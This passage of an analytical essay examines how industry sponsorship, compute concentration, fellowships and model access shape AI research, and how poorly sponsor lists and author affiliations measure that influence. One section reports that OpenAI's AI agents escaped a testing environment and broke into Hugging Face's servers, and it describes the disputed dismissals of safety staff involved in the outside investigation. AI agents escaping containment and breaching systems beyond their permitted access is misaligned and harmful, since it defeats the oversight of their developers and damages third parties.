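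Some participants share their concern. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer and colleagues, 2022) reports an anonymous survey of 60 authors, reviewers and organisers in which industry influence was a major theme. One respondent wrote that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research". That is a plausible account of self-censorship, but it describes company employees, who would face the same pressure at a conference with no sponsors.

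FAccT also publishes criticism of its sponsors. It published the paper by Young and colleagues in 2022, when seven companies were sponsoring the conference. In 2021, it published a critique of large language models whose co-authors included Timnit Gebru, one of the two researchers Google fired. Sponsors therefore had no veto, but we can't tell from published papers how many critics kept quiet.

Researchers could test whether sponsorship discourages criticism by counting the FAccT papers that criticise Google before and after its removal as a sponsor in 2021. They could do the same for companies that remained sponsors. A rise for Google alone would be some evidence that its sponsorship had discouraged criticism. The firings could also explain such a rise, because they gave researchers a new reason to criticise Google around the time its sponsorship ended.

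### Evidence from medicine and tobacco

Medical researchers have studied the effects of industry funding for much longer. Young and colleagues cite two studies in which every industry-sponsored contribution to professional society meetings favoured the sponsor. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) cites research showing that events tobacco companies paid for, such as symposia on second-hand smoke, were more biased and of lower quality than events without tobacco money.

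The findings from the society meetings concern who paid for the research, not who paid for the meeting. To interpret them, we also need to know how often unsponsored contributions favoured the same products. If 95 percent of those did, a figure of 100 percent for sponsored contributions would mean little.

The tobacco symposia are closer to conference sponsorship. Unlike the trading firms that sponsor ICML, though, a tobacco company had one main product and an obvious interest in one question about it. The nearest equivalent in AI is a small event on a subject that affects the reputation of its only sponsor. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a NeurIPS workshop on responsible and reproducible AI that was sponsored only by Facebook.

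The medical results apply best to papers that test a company's own product. A comparison of several AI models has winners and losers, like a drug trial. Researchers could collect such comparisons, record who funded each one, and check whether the funder's model wins more often than in independent tests.

### The critics' case

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies fund academia for some of the same reasons tobacco companies did: to look responsible, to influence universities and events, to steer research questions, and to find sympathetic academics. They argue that funding distorts research even if nobody intends it to, and they don't claim to prove that the companies act deliberately. Lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' internal documents, but no comparable collection exists for technology companies.

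Their evidence on conferences mostly shows that large technology companies were present. NeurIPS had at least two of these companies in its top sponsor tier every year from 2015, and more than five in later years. All but one of its workshops on ethics or fairness between 2015 and 2019 had at least one organiser with a current or recent affiliation with such a company. The exception, on AI in finance, featured four heads of AI from big banks.

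These figures show that companies had opportunities to shape the discussion. To show that companies used those opportunities, Abdalla and Abdalla would have needed to compare the topics or conclusions of workshops with and without company organisers, which is difficult when nearly every workshop has one.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how funding could change a field without changing anyone's mind. A company funds researchers whose methods or opinions already suit it, and then leaves them alone. Those researchers, who may all be honest, publish more, win promotion and become the editors and reviewers who judge everyone else's work. This happened in heart research, where drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to find that certain drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective.

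The same process could happen at conferences. If a company pays only for workshops on technical fixes for bias, researchers who favour technical fixes will get more stage time, though nobody has told them what to say. Most tests for sponsor influence would miss this, because no speaker's opinions would have changed after the money arrived. The best evidence would be a list of the workshops that asked a company for money and did not get it.

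Bak-Coleman and colleagues focus mainly on social media research, where companies control the data as well as much of the funding. They also think researchers often fail to disclose company support. Their stronger evidence is several papers whose authors named a company as a funder but declared no competing interests. They also note that Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people it has funded, while only 472 publications by independent academics acknowledge its support. That comparison is weak because one figure counts people and the other counts papers.

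### Three replies to the critics

Blind review makes it harder for a sponsor to get a weak paper accepted, because reviewers don't know who wrote it and can't easily favour the sponsor's staff. But it blocks only part of the first of the five routes to influence. It can't help with papers that nobody submits, and it doesn't cover invited talks. Abdalla and Abdalla argue against relying on peer review, since medicine has it too and medical researchers never considered it enough.

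Another reply is that a conference with many small sponsors can afford to lose any one of them. This is convincing for ICML but less so for FAccT, where each of the four largest sponsors supplied nearly 10 percent of total income. Having many sponsors also helps less if they want the same thing. Twenty AI companies might all prefer a conference without sessions on regulation, and that shared preference could influence the organizers without any of the companies having to ask.

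The most practical defense of sponsorship is that it pays for people to attend who otherwise couldn't. FAccT spent $190,000 on travel and accessibility grants in 2022, slightly more than it collected in registration fees. To replace all its sponsorship, it would have had to almost triple those fees, assuming attendance stayed the same. A conference with no corporate money might therefore be more independent but have fewer students, activists and researchers from poorer countries, including some of the people Young and colleagues want to hear from.

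FAccT could have run a basic conference for much less. Barocas and Hildebrandt estimate that without sponsors, fees would have fallen nearly $200,000 short of the essential costs. But the five items they count as essential add up to $336,500, which gives a shortfall of about $150,000.

They also make a less common argument, that sponsorship works like a tax on the companies that contribute most to the problems the conference studies. But sponsors can threaten to stop paying, which taxpayers normally can't do. Their case against relying on foundations instead is stronger. Many foundations got their money from industry and still invest in it, and a conference that seeks foundation grants may be competing with campaign groups that have no other source of funding.

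### Proposed safeguards

Princeton CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding* is the second part of Jazwinska's 2022 article on conference funding. Jazwinska makes six proposals for handling company money but doesn't ask conferences to refuse it. The table compares these proposals with FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, which resulted from the dispute over Google.

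| Proposal | What FAccT does |
|---|---|
| Judge sponsors against the conference's values | Committee members can object before the organisers contact a sponsor, and two objections lead to a vote |
| Publish who pays, how much and what they get | Names sponsors and lists the benefits at each price; shares the budget at a meeting and on the conference's Slack |
| Keep sponsors out of decisions about content and speakers | Gives sponsors no say and no reserved slot at any price |
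| Discuss sponsorship openly at the conference | Presents the projected budget at a town hall meeting |
| Don't let industry or one company dominate the sponsors or organisers | No limit in the sponsorship policy |
| Look for money from outside industry | Accepts foundations, which gave 29 percent in 2022 |

FAccT's sponsors pay between $10,000 and $75,000 into a general fund and can't choose how the money is spent. The conference also doesn't support events where sponsors recruit or promote their brand, whereas NeurIPS offers recruitment as a main benefit of sponsorship. ACL, which runs several of the main conferences on language technology, has adopted similar rules that give sponsors no say in the choice of papers, speakers or awards.

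Such rules work well against direct interference, which is the easiest kind of influence to forbid. They do less to prevent self-censorship, because a researcher who hopes for a job at Google still knows who the sponsors are. Companies that aren't allowed to decide how their money is spent can also still choose which conferences to support.

Barocas and Hildebrandt recommend going further by capping each sponsor at 20 percent of the sponsorship money, which would guarantee at least five sponsors and keep the Herfindahl index at or below 0.2. FAccT's four largest sponsors in 2022 were only just over that limit, so the cap would have changed little. Barocas and Hildebrandt also propose keeping industry's share below half, which would have made a much bigger difference, since companies gave 71 percent.

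They would also bar committee members from voting on a sponsor if the members work for it or a direct competitor, or receive money from it. Under that rule, Microsoft's staff could not have voted on Google. Abdalla and Abdalla would prefer to end or sharply reduce financial ties with industry, because disclosure only tells people that a conflict exists. Doing so at FAccT would remove the conflict, but also most of the money that paid for travel.

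Disclosure takes little effort and has the fewest drawbacks. Barocas and Hildebrandt want FAccT to publish each sponsor's payment online and to announce sponsors early enough for authors to withdraw if they object. Medical journals already require authors to declare competing interests, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals that publish technology research to enforce such rules on reviewers and editors too. If large conferences published how much each exhibitor paid and how many papers its staff submitted and had accepted, researchers could check whether a company's acceptance rate changes when it starts or stops paying.

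## Can these measures be trusted when a few developers hold most of the compute and money?

Even if conferences published what every exhibitor paid, the figures would leave out the fellowships, grants and model credits that labs give to outside researchers. One four-month fellowship at Anthropic costs more than the top exhibitor package at ICML, but it doesn't appear on any conference's sponsor list. Author lists have a similar gap, because a university group can depend on a lab's model for years without co-authoring a paper with anyone there. Sponsor lists and affiliations are still useful for some narrow questions, but they are poor measures of how much researchers depend on a few labs.

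### Who has the compute, the models and the money?

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they need from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five labs used in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

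| Lab | Estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90 percent range | Share of estimated world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |
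| Total | 6.13 million | | 38% |

The last column assumes that the equivalent of 16 million H100s was running worldwide, the main scenario in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If chips take longer to install and only 12 million were running, the five labs used about half of that compute. If all 20 million that manufacturers had sold were running, the labs used 31 percent.

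A few companies therefore own most of the compute, but the five labs probably use less than half of it. The labs' share may grow quickly, since OpenAI and Anthropic both seem to be adding compute faster than the industry as a whole.

Companies dominate the development of leading models even more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models released in 2025, of which companies alone produced 87, companies and universities together produced five, and universities alone produced one. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. (The list is a selection, not a census. Epoch AI picks models that set records, are historically important or attract many citations.)

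Companies' share of AI papers badly understates their role in building models. Academics produced 68 percent of AI publications in 2024 and companies 11 percent, leaving out publications with unknown affiliations.

Philanthropic money for AI safety is also concentrated, since Coefficient Giving will probably provide more than half of it in 2026. Its share may be lower, because the $1 billion that the *AI safety funder bulletin* lists for it is its budget for all catastrophic risks.

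Counting funders by name can hide some of the concentration, because the same donor can be behind several of them. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz supply most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he is one of the donors behind Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking scheme.

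### Support that no sponsor list includes

Labs and their suppliers are open about most of their support for outside researchers, and often announce it. But the announcements are scattered across company and government websites, and none of the studies of conference sponsors includes them.

| Programme | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for compute | Four months of safety research with mentors from Anthropic |
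| The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute | £27 million from all partners, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | Grants of £50,000 to £1 million, sometimes with compute |
| Nvidia's pledge to the UK | Compute valued at $250 million over five years | Research on the safety and security of AI agents |
| Joint call by Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others | Up to $10 million | Research on the safety of systems with several AI agents |
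| Mercor AI Safety Fund | $5 million | Researchers' hours, model access, conference stipends and experts' time |

Based on Anthropic's weekly stipend and monthly compute figures, each four-month fellowship costs about $125,000, with about $65,000 for the stipend over roughly 17 weeks and $60,000 for compute. That is more than the $100,000 price of a Diamond sponsorship package at ICML. Anthropic does not appear on the recent sponsor lists of ICML, ICLR or NeurIPS, but more than 80 percent of its earlier fellows produced papers, some of which may well have appeared at those conferences.

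The compute allowance is generous for a student but tiny compared with what a lab uses. At an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour per H100, $15,000 pays for about eight H100s running continuously for a month. OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 for research and training, and at the end of the year that half would have been equivalent to about 870,000 H100s. A researcher who wants to study the largest models still needs a lab's help.

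Access is even harder to value than compute. OpenAI gives its safety fellows a stipend, computing support and credits for using its models, but no access to its internal systems. The credits have a list price, but there is no market price for early access to an unreleased model or permission to look inside a lab's systems, even though either may allow research that nobody else can do.

Mercor's fund is a particular problem for sponsor counts because it can pay for people to attend conferences. Mercor supplies human experts to AI developers. A student who travels to a conference on its money gets the same sort of help as one with a sponsor-funded travel grant, but the conference's website lists only the sponsor that funded the grant.

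Some company support also reaches researchers through another organisation. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces a $7.5 million grant (about £5.6 million) to the Alignment Project. The grant makes up 21 percent of the total fund. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners, but the amounts they gave are not public. If every grant drew on the partners' money in proportion to their contributions, a £450,000 grant would include about £93,000 from OpenAI, but the recipient might reasonably acknowledge only the UK government.

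OpenAI says that its grant doesn't influence which projects are chosen. That is believable for the first round, because the money was for projects that had already been vetted. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and chose 60 after review by experts and a moderation board. OpenAI's contribution could still affect what researchers propose in a later round, if they expect a lab to be among the funders. That round may not come soon, since UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* calls a similar programme in 2026 unlikely.

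The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, one of FAR.AI's supporters, is another intermediary. The fund started in 2023 with a little over $10 million for all its grantees, so labs can't have supplied much more than a third of FAR.AI's $30 million through it, and probably supplied far less.

We cannot set even a rough limit for the OpenAI Foundation. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants under a programme that includes the safety of AI models, but by November 1 it had not published the recipients.

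### An invented example: a lab helps 60 groups

Suppose 100 university groups each write one paper a year for the same conference. One year, an AI lab gives 60 of the groups free access to its best model. The lab doesn't sponsor the conference, and its staff don't write papers with any of them.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that use the lab's free access | 0 | 60 |
| Sponsors on the conference's list | 10 | 10 |
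| Papers with a lab author | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed papers | 0 | 0 |
| Authors who also speak at industry events | 5% | 5% |

More than half of the groups now depend on the lab, but none of the conference measures have changed. If each group's access is worth $20,000, the lab has given away $1.2 million worth of access, the price of twelve Diamond packages at ICML.

How much this matters depends on the terms of access. If the lab can withdraw access at any time, a group that plans to publish embarrassing results risks losing it. The risk is greater if the lab asks to see papers before submission. The lab has much less power over groups that could quickly switch to a rival's model.

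Free access to a model also doesn't guarantee exchange with the lab that provides it. Some groups might discuss their findings with the lab's staff every week, while others might use the model and never speak to anyone there. A register of model credits would show that 60 groups received support, but researchers would still have to ask the groups how much contact they had with the lab.

### How much do university papers rely on company models and data?

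The best measurement of this kind of reliance is a few years old and covers only language research. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language technology. They recorded which models, datasets and earlier results each paper built on, and whether anyone from a company had helped produce them.

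Of the 100 papers, 87 used at least one pre-trained model, meaning one already trained on a large dataset. This was about as common among papers without a company or nonprofit author, 43 of 50, as among the rest. Companies had produced nearly all the models.

Most of the cited models, datasets and results from 2022 had at least one company author. Only 13.3 percent of that year's papers in the field's main archive had one, so Aitken and colleagues conclude that researchers rely on company work at least three times as much as one would expect from its share of papers.

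That comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the archive includes many minor papers and researchers mostly build on prominent ones. In the EMNLP sample, 44 percent of papers had a company author, so a citation share somewhat above half isn't very surprising. The finding about models is stronger because it doesn't depend on the comparison. Aitken and colleagues also say that heavy reliance doesn't prove that companies control the research.

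A developer has little power over someone who has downloaded its model, since it can't take the model back. Newer data suggest that researchers and programmers have also become less dependent on a few companies for such models. Stanford HAI reports that Google and Meta once developed many of the most popular models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, but now account for a fairly small share of downloads. The figures run to August 2025 and include only the 200 most downloaded models each week, which make up about half of all downloads.

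They also leave out models that users can reach only through a company's servers, which was the most common way to release a notable model in 2025 (45 of 95). Some of the reliance may have moved from models that researchers download to models that they pay to use on those servers.

Almost everyone relies on the same chipmaker too. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from a firm that invests in AI companies, projects that Nvidia will account for about 91 percent of the chip mentions in AI papers in 2026. But buying a chip creates no relationship with Nvidia's researchers, and Nvidia can't easily see how a university uses it, so a study of influence should give model access more weight than hardware.

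### Job moves and people with two employers

Affiliations can also make exchange look larger than it was. Suppose four academics write each of 100 papers without any help from companies. Before publication, one author on each of ten papers takes a job at the same company and lists it as their affiliation. The share of mixed papers rises from 0 to 10 percent, and fractional counting credits the company with a quarter of each of the ten papers, or 2.5 papers in total.

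The ten authors may later bring their skills to the lab, but that would be a transfer of people after the research. A mixed share of 10 percent suggests instead that the two sectors worked together on the research.

Real cases will often be less clear. More than 40 percent of Anthropic's earlier fellows received a full-time offer. If a fellow accepts one and then publishes the fellowship project with Anthropic as an affiliation, the paper looks like lab work, and the affiliation is informative because Anthropic paid for the research and supplied the mentor. If the fellow returns to a university and lists only the university, the same paper might look purely academic, unless the mentor is a co-author.

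People with two posts, such as the part-time company researchers Benzel describes, cause a similar problem without changing jobs. Suppose a professor works four days a week at a university and one at a lab, and writes a paper with three students. Full counting credits the lab with a whole paper. If each author instead gets a quarter of the credit, splitting the professor's share equally between the two employers gives the lab 12.5 percent of the paper, and splitting it by working time gives 5 percent. Readers can't tell from any of these figures whether the professor did the work on the university's time or the lab's.

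The simplest fix is for authors to list the employer they had when they did the work and put any new employer in a separate note. Some journals already print a "present address" for authors who have moved.

### Labs can publish less and still gain influence

A lab that restricts what its staff may publish will appear on fewer papers, even if more researchers use its models. Suppose a conference has 1,000 papers every year. One year, a lab has authors on 60 of them, and another 200 papers by universities use its model. After the lab tightens its publication rules, its share of papers falls from 6 to 3 percent, but the number of university papers that use its model rises from 200 to 500.

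A publication delay can at first look like a lasting decline. If a lab finishes ten papers a month and starts holding each one back for six months, 60 come out in the first year instead of 120. In the second year the number returns to 120. A researcher who stopped counting after the first year would wrongly conclude that the lab had halved its publishing.

Some evidence suggests that companies share less than they used to. Developers released no training code for 80 of the 95 notable models in 2025, and released it as open source for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of some of their biggest models or how much data they trained them on. Air Street Press also judges that the largest developers publish less of their best work, though an investor's judgement is weaker evidence than a count of papers.

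Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most cited AI publications seems to fit this explanation. Companies produced 19 of them in 2022 but six in 2024. However, Google had seven on the 2024 list and Microsoft five, so the six apparently exclude papers that companies wrote with other organisations. Some of the drop could be a shift from company-only papers to jointly written ones, which would mean more exchange rather than more secrecy. The list will also change as the newer papers collect citations.

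None of these figures shows that publication rules caused the decline in company authorship at the main AI conferences, since universities' output also grew quickly. To test that, researchers would need to know when each lab changed its rules, how many papers its staff asked to publish, and how many of those papers managers held back or refused.

### What conference data miss: the OpenAI dismissals

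Some of the most important contact between labs and outsiders happens outside conferences. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, Balesni also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang was a programme manager.

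OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini there was a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons, and it didn't connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

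The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him in conversation that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff didn't remove it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, the researchers deny leaking information to the press and say they fear OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

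The public statements don't settle who is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't explain without revealing confidential information, or the researchers may have been doing what their jobs required.

Either way, the main measures would miss this exchange. METR learned things about OpenAI's systems that no university could have found out alone, but through an investigation rather than a conference paper. Even a joint paper by Korbak and METR would not have counted as mixed, because METR is a nonprofit. Balesni's work with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor AI systems wouldn't count either.

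A decline in such contact could also take a long time to show up in the data. If staff at OpenAI now hesitate to talk to outsiders, as the three researchers fear, their papers and talks from earlier projects will still keep appearing for months. The number of mixed papers could even rise while private conversations become less common.

### What each measure can still show

Sponsor counts show which organisations want to be visible at a conference, and they are good enough to detect a change such as the arrival of trading firms at ICML. They don't show who supports the researchers, because they include a company that rents a booth but omit one that only pays for 20 fellows. They can also mislead about which lab a sponsor is helping, since Amazon and Google sponsor conferences under their own names but also rent computing power to Anthropic.

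Weighting sponsors by what they paid is better for judging how easily a conference could survive the loss of one. It works badly for influence over the research at the conference. For ICML's estimated $3.3 million of sponsorship in 2025, the Herfindahl index was 0.021. Suppose a lab that isn't on the list spends $3 million on the people who present there, which would pay for 24 fellowships like Anthropic's. The lab would then provide 47 percent of the combined money, and the index would be

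0.47² + 0.53² × 0.021 ≈ 0.23,

equivalent to about four equal funders instead of 48. The index of 0.021 is right about the conference's income, and 0.23 is a better guide to who pays for the work.

Speaker overlap is useful for checking whether sponsors also supply speakers. But a speaker with a lab grant or a part-time lab post can still be listed under a university. Labs can also send speakers without being sponsors, as they did at FAR.AI's San Diego workshop, where they supplied 27 percent of the speakers. The overlap can therefore be zero at an event where labs are prominent.

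The share of mixed papers is the best of these measures for finding joint work, because these papers have authors from each sector. It can still undercount joint work by missing the lab that supports 60 groups, and overcount it by including the ten authors who moved after finishing their research. Researchers can reduce the overcount by checking authors' earlier papers and web pages to see when they changed employer. They could then report the share with and without recent movers.

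Cross-participation measures whether the same people appear at different kinds of event. It doesn't depend on affiliations, so wrongly listed employers don't affect it, but job moves can still distort it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 academic authors (5 percent) also speak at industry events over nine years. If 20 of them did so only after they had left academia and stopped writing papers, only 3 percent were publishing papers and speaking at industry events during the same period. The 5 percent in the security study may include people who changed jobs in this way. The conference programmes are dated, so this would be easy to check.

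The table lists what conferences would need to publish to fix each measure, and whether the measure's weaknesses also apply to the study by Walter and colleagues.

| Measure | Information that would repair it | Does the problem affect the security study? |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor counts | All outside support for the conference and its workshops, with each sponsor's parent company | Yes, because it relied on main conference lists |
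| Money by sponsor tier | What each sponsor paid, and the value of credits, compute and fellowships that authors received | Yes, and more severely, because it had tiers but no prices |
| Speaker overlap | Every organisation that proposed a talk, and each speaker's recent funding | Yes, because it had no list of unsuccessful proposals |
| Mixed papers | Each author's employer during the work, and any models or data that a company supplied free | No, because it didn't count mixed papers |
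| Cross-participation | A permanent identifier, employer and date for each presenter | Yes, because it matched people by name over nine years |

Dependence on free access to a lab's model is probably a much smaller problem for the security study, because its data end in 2022, the year OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and few security researchers could have relied on such models before then. Anyone who repeats the study with data from 2023 onward will need to ask about model access.

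NeurIPS already requires accepted papers to declare outside support, so it could collect much of this information without a new system. It could add questions about free model access and whether a company had the right to review the paper before submission. Some authors might not want to reveal that a lab gave them an unreleased model, and the lab might forbid them to, so NeurIPS could publish totals for each company without naming the recipients.

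Disclosure forms will not capture a phone call between a lab employee and an outside evaluator. An anonymous survey could detect more of this informal contact by asking authors whether lab staff had commented on their drafts, shared unpublished results or asked them to leave something out. If 30 percent of 200 randomly chosen authors answered yes to one of these questions, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. Persuading the researchers who depend most on a lab to reply would be a larger problem than sampling error.
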